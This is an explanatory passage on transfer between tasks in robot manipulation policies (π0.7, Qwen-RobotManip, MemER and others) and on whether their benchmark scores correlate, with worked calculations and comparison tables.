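### How tasks can interfere

A network that learns several tasks shares many parameters across them, and the tasks may need different values for those parameters. The gradient of a task's error is a list of how fast the error rises as each parameter increases. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient.

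Take a network with two parameters. Task 1 has the gradient g₁ = (3, 1), so its error falls if both parameters decrease. Task 2 has the gradient g₂ = (−2, 2), so its error falls if the first parameter increases and the second decreases. The tasks disagree about the first parameter. Joint training adds the gradients and, with a step size of 0.01, changes the parameters by −0.01 × (1, 3). The change in task 2's error is then approximately

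−0.01 × (g₂·g₂ + g₁·g₂)

The dot product g₁·g₂ is the sum of the products of matching entries, which is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −4. A negative dot product means the gradients conflict. Since g₂·g₂ is 8, the error on task 2 falls by 0.04, half as much as it would with training on task 2 alone.

The conflict does more damage if one task has much larger gradients, as the table shows.

| Training step | Change in task 1's error | Change in task 2's error |
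|---|---|---|
| Each task alone | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Both together | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Each alone, with g₁ three times as large | −0.90 | −0.08 |
| Both together, with g₁ three times as large | −0.78 | +0.04 |
| The same, with gradient surgery | −0.72 | −0.06 |

In the fourth row, task 2 gets worse even though the network is training on it. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Tianhe Yu and colleagues (2020) proposed fixing this by removing the part of each task's gradient that directly opposes the other's. In the example, this restores most of task 2's progress and slows task 1 only slightly.

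Gradients can also agree. If g₂ were (2, 2), the dot product would be 8, and a joint step would reduce task 2's error by 0.16, twice as much as a step on task 2 alone. This is positive transfer within a single step. Even when two tasks' gradients conflict in one step, training a large network may still reach parameters that suit both.

Another kind of interference comes from demonstrators who do the same thing in different ways. Suppose half reach around a vase by moving 10 cm to the left and half by moving 10 cm to the right. A policy that minimises squared error will predict the average movement, which goes straight into the vase. Modern action experts avoid this by learning a range of possible movements, but they will still copy clumsy demonstrations along with skilful ones unless something in the input distinguishes the two.

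### Gato, PaLM-E and Open X-Embodiment

The first large generalist systems gave mixed evidence of transfer. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) describes DeepMind's Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Training on other tasks helped Gato learn some new tasks from few demonstrations, but it did not help with an Atari boxing game, whose images look unlike those of most other tasks.

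Google's PaLM-E followed in 2023. Danny Driess and colleagues trained it on a mixture of robot tasks and web data. In one set of planning tests, it succeeded more than twice as often as when it was trained only on data from the robot being tested. But PaLM-E wrote its plans in text and separate policies carried them out, so the result concerns deciding what to do next and provides little evidence about transfer between movements.

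Open X-Embodiment, also from 2023, tested movement. Laboratories around the world pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. For laboratories with little data, a small policy trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often on average than each laboratory's existing method. For laboratories with plenty of data, the small policy did no better than one trained only on the laboratory's own data, but a much larger policy benefited from the pool, plausibly because a small policy has less capacity to learn conflicting tasks separately. The larger policy also succeeded about three times as often as its predecessor at skills that the pool contained only for a different robot.

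### Trained tasks and changed conditions

Later studies compared single-task and multi-task training more carefully. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Jose Barreiros and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute trained multi-task policies on about 1,700 hours of robot data and compared them with single-task policies in blind, randomised trials. After fine-tuning, the multi-task policies succeeded more often and were more robust to changed conditions. They could also learn new tasks with a third to a fifth as much data. Without fine-tuning, their advantage was inconsistent.

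In a second study from the institute, Lin, Arora and colleagues compared which additional training data help. They trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials (*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, presented at Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026). The baseline learned from 523 hours of data on 403 tasks, all for the robot it would control. Other policies also learned from images with text, descriptions of robot movements, videos of people, or 1,150 hours of recordings from 12 other robot set-ups.

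Training on recordings from other robots improved the policies' performance on tasks they had not practised and in scenes with altered lighting, textures and camera positions. No type of additional data made a statistically significant difference on practised tasks in familiar conditions. The unpractised tasks used familiar objects and surroundings, so they mainly tested whether the policies could combine known elements in new ways.

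Lin and colleagues also compared three ways of learning three long household tasks from 200 demonstrations each. A policy with no earlier robot training did worst, one with earlier training on the 403 tasks did better, and one that had also learned from all the helpful extra data did best, completing 90.2% of the steps on average. The paper gives the gaps as percentage improvements, but it is unclear whether these are relative, so earlier training on the 403 tasks added either about 10 or about 20 percentage points.

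Joint training gave a smaller and less certain gain in RynnBrain. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate policy for each of three tasks, then a single policy on several tasks and robots together. Average success rose from 86.67% to 91.67%, a difference of three trials out of 60. The whole difference came from one task, pouring wine, where successes rose from 16 to 19 out of 20. If joint training made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about a third of the time. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more robots. The result is stronger evidence that joint training did no serious harm than that it helped.

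*MemER* (Sridhar, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for robot tasks that require memory, such as finding an object in a bin that the robot searched a minute earlier. One model chooses which camera images to remember and what to do next, and a second controls the arm. The researchers trained a separate version on each task and another version on all the tasks together. On the original tasks, the multi-task version did about as well as the single-task versions. When they swapped the objects between a search task and a dusting task, the multi-task version did clearly better.

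The multi-task version did better because it had already seen all of the objects, though in a different task, while each single-task version had seen none of them. The gain came from combining a task from one set of demonstrations with objects from another, not from training on dusting making MemER better at searching.

*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) shows, in a much larger comparison, which changes robot training prepares a policy for. The team started two policies from the same kind of vision-language model, trained one on about 38,100 hours of manipulation data, and then fine-tuned both for simulated tests. The figures are success rates in percent.

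| Test | Without earlier robot training | With earlier robot training |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar conditions | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| LIBERO, new backgrounds | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| LIBERO, reworded instructions | 88.1 | 85.6 |
| LIBERO, new camera positions | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| LIBERO, new starting positions of the robot | 44.9 | 75.5 |
| RoboTwin, extra objects on the table | 24.6 | 61.3 |
| RoboTwin, several changes at once | 22.6 | 62.6 |

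Earlier robot training had little room to help in familiar conditions, because both policies scored close to 100%. The vision-language model seems to have supplied enough knowledge to handle new backgrounds and wording without that training. The training did help when the camera moved, the arm started somewhere unusual or clutter surrounded the target. The two policies differ in total training as well as in task variety, so the gaps between them don't measure multi-task transfer alone.

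### π0.7 and the problem of mixed data

If variety helps, even poor demonstrations and failed attempts may be useful training data, but a policy that imitates everything also imitates the failures. Suppose 70% of the demonstrations for a task use a method that works 95% of the time, and the other 30% use one that works half the time. A perfect imitator will succeed in 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50%, or 81.5%, of its attempts. If each demonstration is labeled with its method, the developers can ask for the better method and get 95%, while the policy still learns about objects and movements from the other demonstrations.

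π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, uses labels of this kind. Each training example can include the robot's next subtask, the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a mark for whether the robot made a mistake. A quarter of the examples also include subgoal images, pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. Training leaves out some of this information at random so that the policy can work without it. In use, Ai and colleagues always ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recordings for that task. A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters can supply the subgoal images.

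They tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the demonstrations by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, each with and without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the data fell. Without labels, adding the weaker demonstrations could make the policy worse. More data can therefore cause either positive or negative transfer, depending on whether the policy can distinguish better demonstrations from weaker ones.

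In a second test, the researchers trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the one without the most varied data did substantially worse on short tasks that the researchers had not collected data for. This is some of the most direct evidence that the variety of tasks, not only the quantity of data, helps a robot with new tasks.

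π0.7 also matched policies that Physical Intelligence had specialised, through reinforcement learning, in making espresso, building boxes or folding laundry. It folded the most varied laundry and built boxes faster than the specialists did. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because π0.7 trained on recordings of those specialists at work. When the researchers left out recordings from earlier policies, performance fell on all of these tasks. A generalist can inherit a specialist's skill in this way without any help from unrelated tasks.

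### New tasks

The researchers tested π0.7 on tasks for which they had deliberately collected no robot data. It could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, spin a desk fan and wipe a pair of headphones. Longer tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, were too complex for it to attempt from a single instruction, but a person could talk the robot through them one step at a time. The researchers then used records of this coaching to train a second model to give the instructions. On five tasks, the robot did about as well with this model as with a human coach, and nobody had to demonstrate the movements.

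These successes depend on following unfamiliar instructions, which earlier policies often failed to do when a scene was strongly associated with a different action. In π0.7's training data, for example, rubbish goes in the bin and dishes go in a tub. When told to do the reverse, π0.7 complied far more often than its predecessors. When it had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the opposite of what its data showed, it needed the generated subgoal images to succeed. Part of its ability to handle new tasks therefore comes from an image generator trained on web data.

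Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90% on familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot. They warn that it is hard to establish that a task is new when the dataset is so large. A robot may have wiped something similar during another task, and some appliances in the coached tasks appear in videos of people or in other laboratories' data. The researchers regard recombining known parts as the essence of generalising to new tasks. Whether a robot recombines old skills or invents new ones matters for the theory of transfer, because recombination requires every important part to be somewhere in the data, but it makes little difference to a user who wants a sweet potato cooked.

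### New combinations of task and robot

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 could fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, although the company had collected no laundry data on that robot. Most of its laundry data came from a lighter two-armed robot, on which people usually tilt the gripper and pin the cloth against the table. The UR5e arms are longer and heavier and sit at the sides of the table. With them, π0.7 grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits the heavier arms better, so it did more than replay the recorded movements.

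The researchers compared π0.7 with ten of their most experienced operators, who had averaged 375 hours of steering robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each operator had three attempts and no practice. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, versus 80% for π0.7 with subgoal images. The similarity is impressive, but with only 30 human attempts, the operators' true success rate could be between about 63% and 90%.

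π0.7 had already learned other tasks on the UR5e, so the shirt test, like MemER's test with swapped objects, combined two things the policy had learned separately. How well tasks transferred still depended on the difference between the robots' bodies. When the data for a table-setting task came from several robots, π0.7 and its two predecessors all transferred it well to another robot. When two packing tasks were recorded only on the large UR5e, the oldest policy, π0.5, did very poorly on a smaller robot, while the newer two did well. π0.7 did far better than both predecessors at bagging a shirt with one large arm after training with two small ones.

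This partly supports the prediction from embodied cognition that skills transfer best between similar bodies. But the limit on how different the bodies can be is not fixed, since each generation of policies transferred skills between less similar bodies than the last.

### A common description of movement

Part of the gap between robots comes from how datasets record movement. For example, two robots might face each other across a table, with a camera above them. If both move a cup 5 cm towards the right of the picture, one records +5 and the other −5, because each measures sideways movement from its own base. A policy that trains on both recordings and can't tell which robot it is controlling will learn to move the cup an average of 0 cm.

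Qwen-RobotManip avoids this by describing the gripper's movements as the camera sees them, so that similar-looking movements have similar numbers. Every robot uses the same list of 80 values, with fixed places for each arm's joints, gripper and fingers, and training ignores the places a robot doesn't use. The policy can also receive a record of its own recent movements, from which it can infer how the robot responds.

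The Qwen Team fine-tuned policies on simulated demonstrations from one robot, then tested them with its arms replaced by three other kinds. Scenes, camera positions and the gripper's starting position stayed the same. Qwen-RobotManip succeeded in 23.9% of attempts with the new arms, compared with about 61% with the original arms in similarly altered scenes. π0.5 succeeded in 7.5%, compared with about 48%. Qwen-RobotManip kept roughly two fifths of its original success rate, and π0.5 kept about a sixth.

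A shared description of movement probably explains part of this advantage, but the two policies also learned from different data. Qwen-RobotManip's earlier training had included arms of the same or closely related kinds, although the demonstrations for these tasks did not. Most of its attempts still failed. Using a practised skill on a different arm is still much harder than using it under different lighting or on a different table.

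### Learning from people's hands

Human hands differ from a two-fingered gripper more than most robots differ from each other, so learning from videos of people is a demanding test of transfer between bodies. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Simar Kareer and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, with collaborators, 2025) treated people as one more embodiment and tested robots on situations that appeared only in the human videos. The videos nearly doubled performance when the policy had first trained on a wide enough range of scenes, tasks and robots, but helped little otherwise. The researchers found that varied robot training had led the policy to represent human and robot data in similar ways.

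Lin and colleagues extracted motion codes, which represent the movement between frames, and written descriptions of what the person did from human videos. The motion codes helped when robot data were scarce, but the benefit disappeared as robot data grew. The descriptions improved performance on new tasks and with new objects even when robot data were plentiful. In their experiment, knowledge that people can put into words transferred more reliably than motion. Kareer and colleagues' results suggest that motion can transfer too, but only to a policy that has already learned from many bodies.

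Qwen-RobotManip took a more direct approach and replaced the person in the video with a robot. Its software estimates the position of each hand, removes the arms from the video and draws in a robot making the corresponding movements. This turned about 1,900 hours of human video into about 24,800 hours of artificial robot data for 15 kinds of arm, nearly two thirds of the policy's manipulation data.

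### Forgetting old tasks

All of these policies learned their tasks together. When a robot learns tasks one after another, learning the later ones can erase the earlier ones, for the same reason that gradients conflict. Suppose that one parameter, w, should be 0 for an old task and 1 for a new one, and that each task's error is the squared distance between w and that task's ideal value. Fine-tuning on the new task alone moves w from 0 to 1, which lowers the new task's error from 1 to 0 and raises the old task's error from 0 to 1. The old data are no longer in the training mixture, so no gradient from the old task opposes the change.

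Stopping at 0.8 would be a better compromise. The new task's error would be 0.04, while the old task's would be 0.64 instead of 1. Sridhar and colleagues used this idea in MemER. The model that chose what to do next needed about 5,000 training steps on expert demonstrations, and afterwards it performed less well when the arm froze or had to try again. The researchers averaged its parameters with those of the original model, giving the fine-tuned values a weight of 0.8. This improved performance or left it unchanged on every task.

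Another remedy is to keep some of the old data in the training mixture. Lin and colleagues found that training on images with text until the end helped policies handle unfamiliar objects. Data from other robots worked best early in training, before the policy specialised in the robot it would control. A policy may therefore need continued training to retain some kinds of knowledge but not others.

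Fine-tuning can also damage a policy in a way that ordinary tests miss. The Qwen Team describes policies that stop using their instructions because each scene in a small dataset nearly always calls for the same action. Such a policy scores well on the tasks in the dataset but fails when the same scene comes with a different request. On a benchmark designed to detect this, all the policies first learned from the same demonstrations. Qwen-RobotManip then followed 72.2% of new instructions and π0.5 followed 49.6%. StarVLA, which had no large-scale robot training, followed only 29.4%, although it had beaten π0.5 on the standard version of the benchmark.

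Methods that protect old skills can make new ones slower to learn. Bo Liu and colleagues, who introduced the LIBERO benchmark in 2023, found that policies learned later tasks better when they were simply fine-tuned on one task after another than when they were trained with methods designed to prevent forgetting. A robot's score on its newest task is therefore a poor measure of how well it can still do earlier ones.

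### Is the transfer broad or local?

Robots can transfer learning between physical tasks more broadly than the infant studies might suggest. Adolph's babies had to learn about drop-offs again in each new posture, whereas π0.7 could fold shirts with robot arms that had never folded one. But the best-documented gains involve new combinations of familiar tasks, objects and robots. None of the studies here shows that practicing one skill gives a robot a very different skill whose parts are missing from its training data.

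Robot policies differ greatly in how well they combine learned skills in new ways, even on the same test. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Qwen-RobotManip succeeded in 68.6% of short tasks, 20.1% of long tasks that it had trained on and 14.9% of long tasks that it had not. Low success on long tasks is expected, since a policy that completes each step 68.6% of the time would finish five steps in a row only 15% of the time. Qwen-RobotManip's success rate was about a quarter lower on the new long tasks than on the ones it had trained on. For RLDX-1, the next best policy overall, the rate was about four fifths lower, falling from 27.5% to 5.4%.

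There is weaker evidence that skills transfer because a model has a body. If embodied cognition is right, robot training should help with new physical tasks more than text and images about the same activities do. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, images with text and written descriptions of robot and human movements produced the largest gains on new tasks, while recordings from other robots helped less. The experiments did not match the amounts of each kind of data, and every policy also trained on the robot it would control, so this is not a decisive test. But the results suggest that much of what policies carry from task to task is knowledge of objects, space and instructions, which a model can also learn without controlling a robot.

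Transfer shows up mainly on unfamiliar tasks, so its effect on capability profiles should depend on which tasks are tested. When every policy has practised the same tasks, most policies score close to the maximum on them, and transfer can't raise their scores much. Policies that have learned more reusable knowledge should score higher on many tasks when the tests involve new objects, layouts and combinations.

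## Do robot policies that are good at one task tend to be good at others?

Measuring correlation, unlike measuring transfer, requires many different policies. Two studies from November 2026 provide the most direct evidence, and at first they seem to disagree. Yang and colleagues could predict a policy's results on one benchmark from its results on others. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues found that a policy's rank on one robot did little to predict its rank on another.

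### One scale for 44 policies

Yang and colleagues collected 395,092 simulated trials of 44 policies released between December 2022 and October 2026. The trials cover 212 test cases, each a task under particular conditions, from four benchmarks. LIBERO and SimplerEnv use one robot arm, while RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo use two. RoboDojo is the hardest, and its simulated tasks test generalisation, memory, precision, long sequences and open-ended instructions, according to *RoboDojo* (2026).

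Most of the policies ran on only one or two of the benchmarks, so their raw scores aren't comparable. Yang and colleagues put them all on one scale with the equation

log[P/(1 − P)] = (μ + γ − β)/174

Here P is the policy's expected score on a test case, between 0 and 1, with partial credit for some unfinished attempts. The policy's general capability, μ, is the same on every benchmark. Its offset, γ, is how far its capability on one benchmark is above or below μ. The difficulty of the test case is β. All three are in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, and dividing by 174 converts them to natural log odds.

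Suppose a policy has a general capability of 1,800 and an offset of +100 on some benchmark. On a test case from that benchmark with a difficulty of 1,500, it has a lead of 400 points, which means odds of 10 to 1 and an expected score of 91%. With an offset of −300, it would have no lead and an expected score of 50%.

The offsets matter most for correlation. If they were all zero, every benchmark would rank the policies in the same order, apart from chance. If they varied much more than general capability does, a policy's results on one benchmark would be almost useless for predicting its results on another.

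### Predicting a hidden benchmark

To test the scale, the researchers took the 25 policies that had run on at least two benchmarks. They hid all of a policy's results on one benchmark, refitted the model and predicted the hidden results from the rest. For comparison, they also predicted that the policy would match the average of the other policies on the same tasks. Errors in the table are in percentage points of the mean score.

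| Hidden benchmark | Policies | Error, model | Error, average of other policies | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | 19 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 85% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 14 | 9.6 | 18.5 | 84% |
| LIBERO | 19 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 71% |
| SimplerEnv | 9 | 9.4 | 15.5 | 72% |
| All 61 cases | 25 | 6.8 | 11.9 | |

Random guesses would put half the pairs in the right order. The study of 61 fine-tuned language models found that two written benchmarks typically agree on the order of about 76% of pairs of models, so robot benchmarks seem to agree about as well as written ones. The comparison slightly favours the robot policies, because each prediction about them could use up to three other benchmarks.

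Predictions were less reliable between one-arm and two-arm benchmarks. The model predicted RoboTwin 2.0 scores from RoboDojo scores alone with an error of 8.3 points, compared with 18.5 points when using the average of other policies. Its error from LIBERO scores alone was 12.9 points, worse than the 10.1 points from ignoring the policy's own results. LIBERO scores did help to predict RoboDojo scores, so predictions between the two types of benchmark did not always fail.

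The model's largest error was for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that ranks only 38th of 44 in general capability. The model predicted that it would score 58.3% on LIBERO, but it scored 97.2%. Its level on LIBERO is 657 points above its level on RoboDojo, where it almost never succeeds. That gap multiplies the odds of success by 10^(657/400), or about 44, so a task that it would complete half the time at its LIBERO level is one it would fail 98% of the time at its RoboDojo level. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to fine-tuning, because developers usually train a separate copy of a policy for each benchmark, and the study counts these copies as one policy.

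Rankings can also change when the robot and task stay the same. RoboTwin 2.0 tests each task in both clean and randomised scenes. Randomisation lowered some policies' scores far more than others'. These losses have a standard deviation of 262 points, close to the 240-point standard deviation of general capability across all 44 policies.

The test is good evidence that robot policies' scores correlate. It is weaker evidence for a single general factor, because the model has only one general capability by design, and Yang and colleagues did not compare it with a version that has two or more.

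### Five policies on four robots

RoboColosseum used four real robots: the SO-101 (a cheap single arm), the Franka (a research arm), the Bimanual-YAM (a two-armed robot) and the Unitree G1 (a walking humanoid). Nguyen and colleagues chose five tasks for each robot and recorded 100 demonstrations of each task. They fine-tuned five VLAs separately on each task's demonstrations and gave each policy 25 trials per task.

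No policy completed any task on the humanoid, so the researchers ranked the policies by progress, the average share of a task's steps that each policy completed.

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | Bimanual-YAM | G1 humanoid | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| π0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| G0.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 14 |

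Nguyen and colleagues summarise the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. For m rankings of n policies,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the rank sums and their average. The average here is 12, so S is 1 + 16 + 1 + 16 + 4 = 38, and W = 12 × 38/(16 × 120) = 0.24. That sounds like weak agreement, but it is no agreement at all, because unrelated rankings give an average W of 1/m, or 0.25.

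The average rank correlation between pairs of robots is

(mW − 1)/(m − 1) = (4 × 0.24 − 1)/3 = −0.01

For language models, Epoch AI's median is 0.73, and the range after adjusting for size or date is roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

The estimate of −0.01 is unreliable. With only five policies, the average correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 by chance if the rankings were unrelated. Each robot also had its own tasks and surroundings, so the changes in rank may have little to do with the robots' bodies.

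The humanoid ranking is especially doubtful. Average progress ranged only from 13.3% to 23.2%, and the top two policies were half a percentage point apart. On most of the tasks, a policy earned its first credit just by walking forward. Without the humanoid, W is 0.51 and the average correlation is 0.27.

Fine-tuning may also have affected the rankings. The researchers trained all of GR00T N1.7's parameters for the Franka and the Bimanual-YAM but froze its vision-language part for the SO-101, the only robot on which the model ranked first. An earlier attempt to train only GR00T's action network, with very large batches, produced a policy that predicted the same movement every time. Scores after fine-tuning therefore depend partly on how well the training method suits the robot.

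### Tasks on the same robot

The success rates for individual tasks show whether skills go together on a single robot. These are the percentages for the Franka.

| Task | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a laptop | 4 | 68 | 28 | 0 | 20 |
| Put a mug on a coaster | 12 | 100 | 56 | 0 | 48 |
| Open a drawer | 64 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Put a marker in a holder | 76 | 76 | 88 | 0 | 0 |
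| Put a towel in a basket | 56 | 96 | 100 | 80 | 36 |

The averages for the laptop and the mug are 24 and 43.2. Multiplying each policy's distances from these averages and adding up the products gives 4,192. The squared distances add up to 2,944 for the laptop and 6,252.8 for the mug, so

r = 4,192/√(2,944 × 6,252.8) = 0.98

The same calculation for the drawer and marker tasks gives a correlation of −768/√(8,588.8 × 7,776), or −0.09. LingBot-VLA v2 opened the drawer every time but never got the marker into the holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker in 88% of trials.

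Neither correlation is reliable by itself, because each is based on only five policies. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to nearly 1 for the first pair of tasks, and from −0.90 to 0.86 for the second. Averages over many pairs are more useful. The ten pairs of Franka tasks have an average correlation of 0.34. On the SO-101 and the Bimanual-YAM, the average is 0.58, and all twenty pairs correlate positively.

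Across the three robots, tasks on the same robot therefore correlate at about 0.50. This is far above the correlation of 0.17 between children's motor skills, and it is at the bottom of the adjusted range for language models.

If tasks on different robots also correlated at 0.50, the policies' averages over five tasks should correlate at 5 × 0.50/(1 + 4 × 0.50), or 0.83, between robots. This is higher than 0.50 because averages correlate more strongly than single tasks, as the children's total motor scores did. The correlation in the data is only 0.27, so policies seem to perform more consistently across tasks on one robot than across different robots. This fits the prediction from embodied cognition that skills are partly specific to a body. But all the tasks on one robot also share its cameras, its method of recording demonstrations and, for each policy, much the same training recipe, and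 any of these could raise the correlations.

Changes in conditions seem to disturb rankings less. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ranks five policies in the real world under each of four types of change: appearance, layout, instructions and required behaviour. Kendall's W for the four rankings is 0.74, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.65 between pairs of rankings. The top-ranked policy can still change, however. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) compares nine policies on one low-cost arm, and π0.5 had the highest average in familiar conditions, while MolmoAct2 had the highest in new ones.

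### Skill before and after fine-tuning

RoboColosseum also has an Open Track, in which local evaluators make up tasks and policies attempt them without task-specific training. Over 41 days, evaluators at 124 sites ran 5,699 comparisons between pairs of systems, including general-purpose models. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as stacking, opening and closing, and using tools.

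MolmoAct2 had the highest estimated score of the five VLAs in all six categories. This suggests some general skill, although its success rate was never above 13%. It may also have had an advantage because its developers compiled the VLAs' training data for two of the three robots in this track.

Success without task-specific training (the Open Track) did not predict success after it. The rank correlation between the two tracks was −0.20 on the SO-101, −0.40 on the Franka and 0.20 on the Bimanual-YAM. On the Franka, π0.5 came last of the five policies in the Open Track but first after 100 demonstrations of each task. Some of this disagreement is noise, especially on the SO-101. When the researchers split the Open Track sites into two halves, the two rankings of all the systems correlated at 0.82 on the Franka and the Bimanual-YAM but at only 0.30 on the SO-101. The tracks also used different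 tasks and started from different versions of each policy. Still, a policy's current skill and its ability to learn new tasks may be partly separate capabilities, and evaluators can't assume that a policy strong in one is strong in the other.

### How both studies can be right

Yang and colleagues' policies span almost four years, and the latest are far more capable than the earliest. RoboColosseum's five policies all came out between April 2025 and July 2026. Their narrower range of capability should lower the correlations, and the model of capability and offsets gives a rough estimate of how much.

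If general capability has variance V across a group of policies, and the offsets have variance G and are independent of general capability, the policies' levels on two benchmarks correlate at V/(V + G). Yang and colleagues set the standard deviation of the offsets at 174 points because that value best predicted the hidden results.

| Group | Standard deviation of general capability | Implied correlation |
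|---|---|---|
| All 44 policies | 240 points | about 0.7 |
| All 44, after removing the trend over time | 161 points | about 0.5 |
| Four of RoboColosseum's five policies | 107 points | about 0.3 |

The second row uses the finding that release date accounts for 55% of the variance in general capability. The last row leaves out LingBot-VLA v2, which Yang and colleagues did not rate. That row's result is close to the 0.27 that RoboColosseum found across three robots, but with so few policies the match is partly luck.

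The studies are therefore compatible. You can expect a policy from late 2026 to beat one from 2023 on almost any benchmark, but one benchmark isn't enough to choose between two policies of the same generation. The first two rows also resemble the figures for language models before and after adjustment, so robot policies' scores seem to be about as correlated as those of language models, or slightly less. Neither study shows the stronger correlations that the hypothesis predicts from embodied multi-task training.

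### Does a better vision-language model make a better robot policy?

Differences between the vision-language models that VLAs start from could make robot skills correlated across policies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM4VLA* with nine open models with 1.7 to 31 billion parameters. They turned each into a robot policy in the same way, adding less than 1% new parameters, and trained all the policies on the same demonstrations with the same settings.

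The policies were then tested in simulation on three benchmarks. In Calvin, a policy attempts chains of five tasks in a scene with unfamiliar colours, and the score is how many tasks in a chain it completes. SimplerEnv has four short tasks, with 24 trials each. The third test, the hardest part of LIBERO, has ten long tasks, with 50 trials each.

The researchers measured general ability by averaging each model's published scores on up to 18 benchmarks, most of which consist of questions about images or videos. The top row of the table shows how these averages correlated with success at robot control. The other rows are based on the nine policies' scores on the robot tests.

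| | Calvin | SimplerEnv | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0.84 | −0.36 | −0.19 |
| Calvin | | −0.67 | −0.20 |
| SimplerEnv | | | 0.17 |

Models that were better at answering questions about pictures made better robot policies on Calvin, but not on SimplerEnv or LIBERO. The models' rankings also differed across the three robot tests. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin, first on SimplerEnv and second on LIBERO.

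The high correlation with Calvin is less reliable than it looks because it mostly reflects a gap between the six Qwen models and the other three. Those three did worst on Calvin. They also had no scores on most of the general benchmarks, so the researchers estimated their ability from a few specialised tests and marked the results down. Among the four Qwen3-VL models, the smallest did best on Calvin.

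Noise affects the negative correlations too. With so few trials, each model's average score on SimplerEnv has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, while the standard deviation across models is only 5.7. Leaving out Kosmos-2 weakens the correlation between Calvin and SimplerEnv from −0.67 to −0.53. The true correlation may well be near zero, but these results don't suggest a strong positive one.

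Results on real robots are also mixed. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compares policies built on three vision-language models. The Gemma 4 policy did well on structured tasks, but only the PaliGemma2 policy ever folded a shirt.

### Does practice with robot questions help?

Some developers first train the vision-language model to answer questions about robot scenes, for example by pointing to an object or judging a distance. Zhang and colleagues tested seven versions of Qwen2.5-VL with extra training of this general kind. Policies built from all seven did slightly worse on Calvin than policies built from the original models. The extra training improved one version's performance on questions about robot recordings by 60%, but the policy built from it completed an average of 3.76 tasks on Calvin, down from 3.86.

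None of the seven losses exceeded 5%, so the safest conclusion is that the extra training didn't help. In RynnBrain 1.1, however, similar training raised success on three long tasks. The benefit probably depends on the data and the tests, but we can't tell from these experiments which matters.

General vision-language training was still essential. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B started from random parameters instead of trained ones, its Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 1.38 and its SimplerEnv score from 48% to 16%. Beyond a certain level, though, more general ability does not reliably improve control.

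Vision was the main bottleneck. Freezing the part of a seven-billion-parameter model that processes images cut its Calvin score from 4.06 to 2.82, while freezing the part that represents words barely changed it. The researchers then trained another model to predict recorded robot movements from real photographs. With the image-processing part frozen afterwards, this training raised the model's SimplerEnv score from 27.6% to 45.7%, but only if that part had been free to change during the training. The visual details that help with answering questions apparently differ from those that help with moving a gripper.

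*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) supports this with a score calculated from the internal features of 12 fine-tuned VLAs. The score correlated with SimplerEnv success at 0.69 when it used image features, but at only 0.24 when it used instruction features.

Visual features for control may therefore be a shared component, like gripping, that links physical skills to one another but not to written ones.

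### What does a benchmark score measure?

All of these correlations assume that a high score reflects skill at the task. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines five common benchmarks and finds that this assumption is often doubtful.

They built a deliberately simple policy with 90 million parameters and no earlier training on large robot datasets. It couldn't read instructions and instead received a code for each task. On three of LIBERO's four parts, it came within one percentage point of the best published result. The same design did far worse on harder benchmarks, scoring 60.4% on the clean version of RoboTwin 2.0, where the best result was 95.8%, and 18.8% on RoboCasa, where the best was 79.2%. A policy can therefore score well on LIBERO without general skill, which helps explain how OpenVLA-OFT could do so well there and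 so badly on RoboDojo.

Policies can also overfit to the details of a test. Calvin's training data has blocks in many positions, but its test always starts them in the same places. When Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions from the training range, the policy X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 tasks, down from 4.17. Two older policies' scores fell less, so the differences between policies also narrowed.

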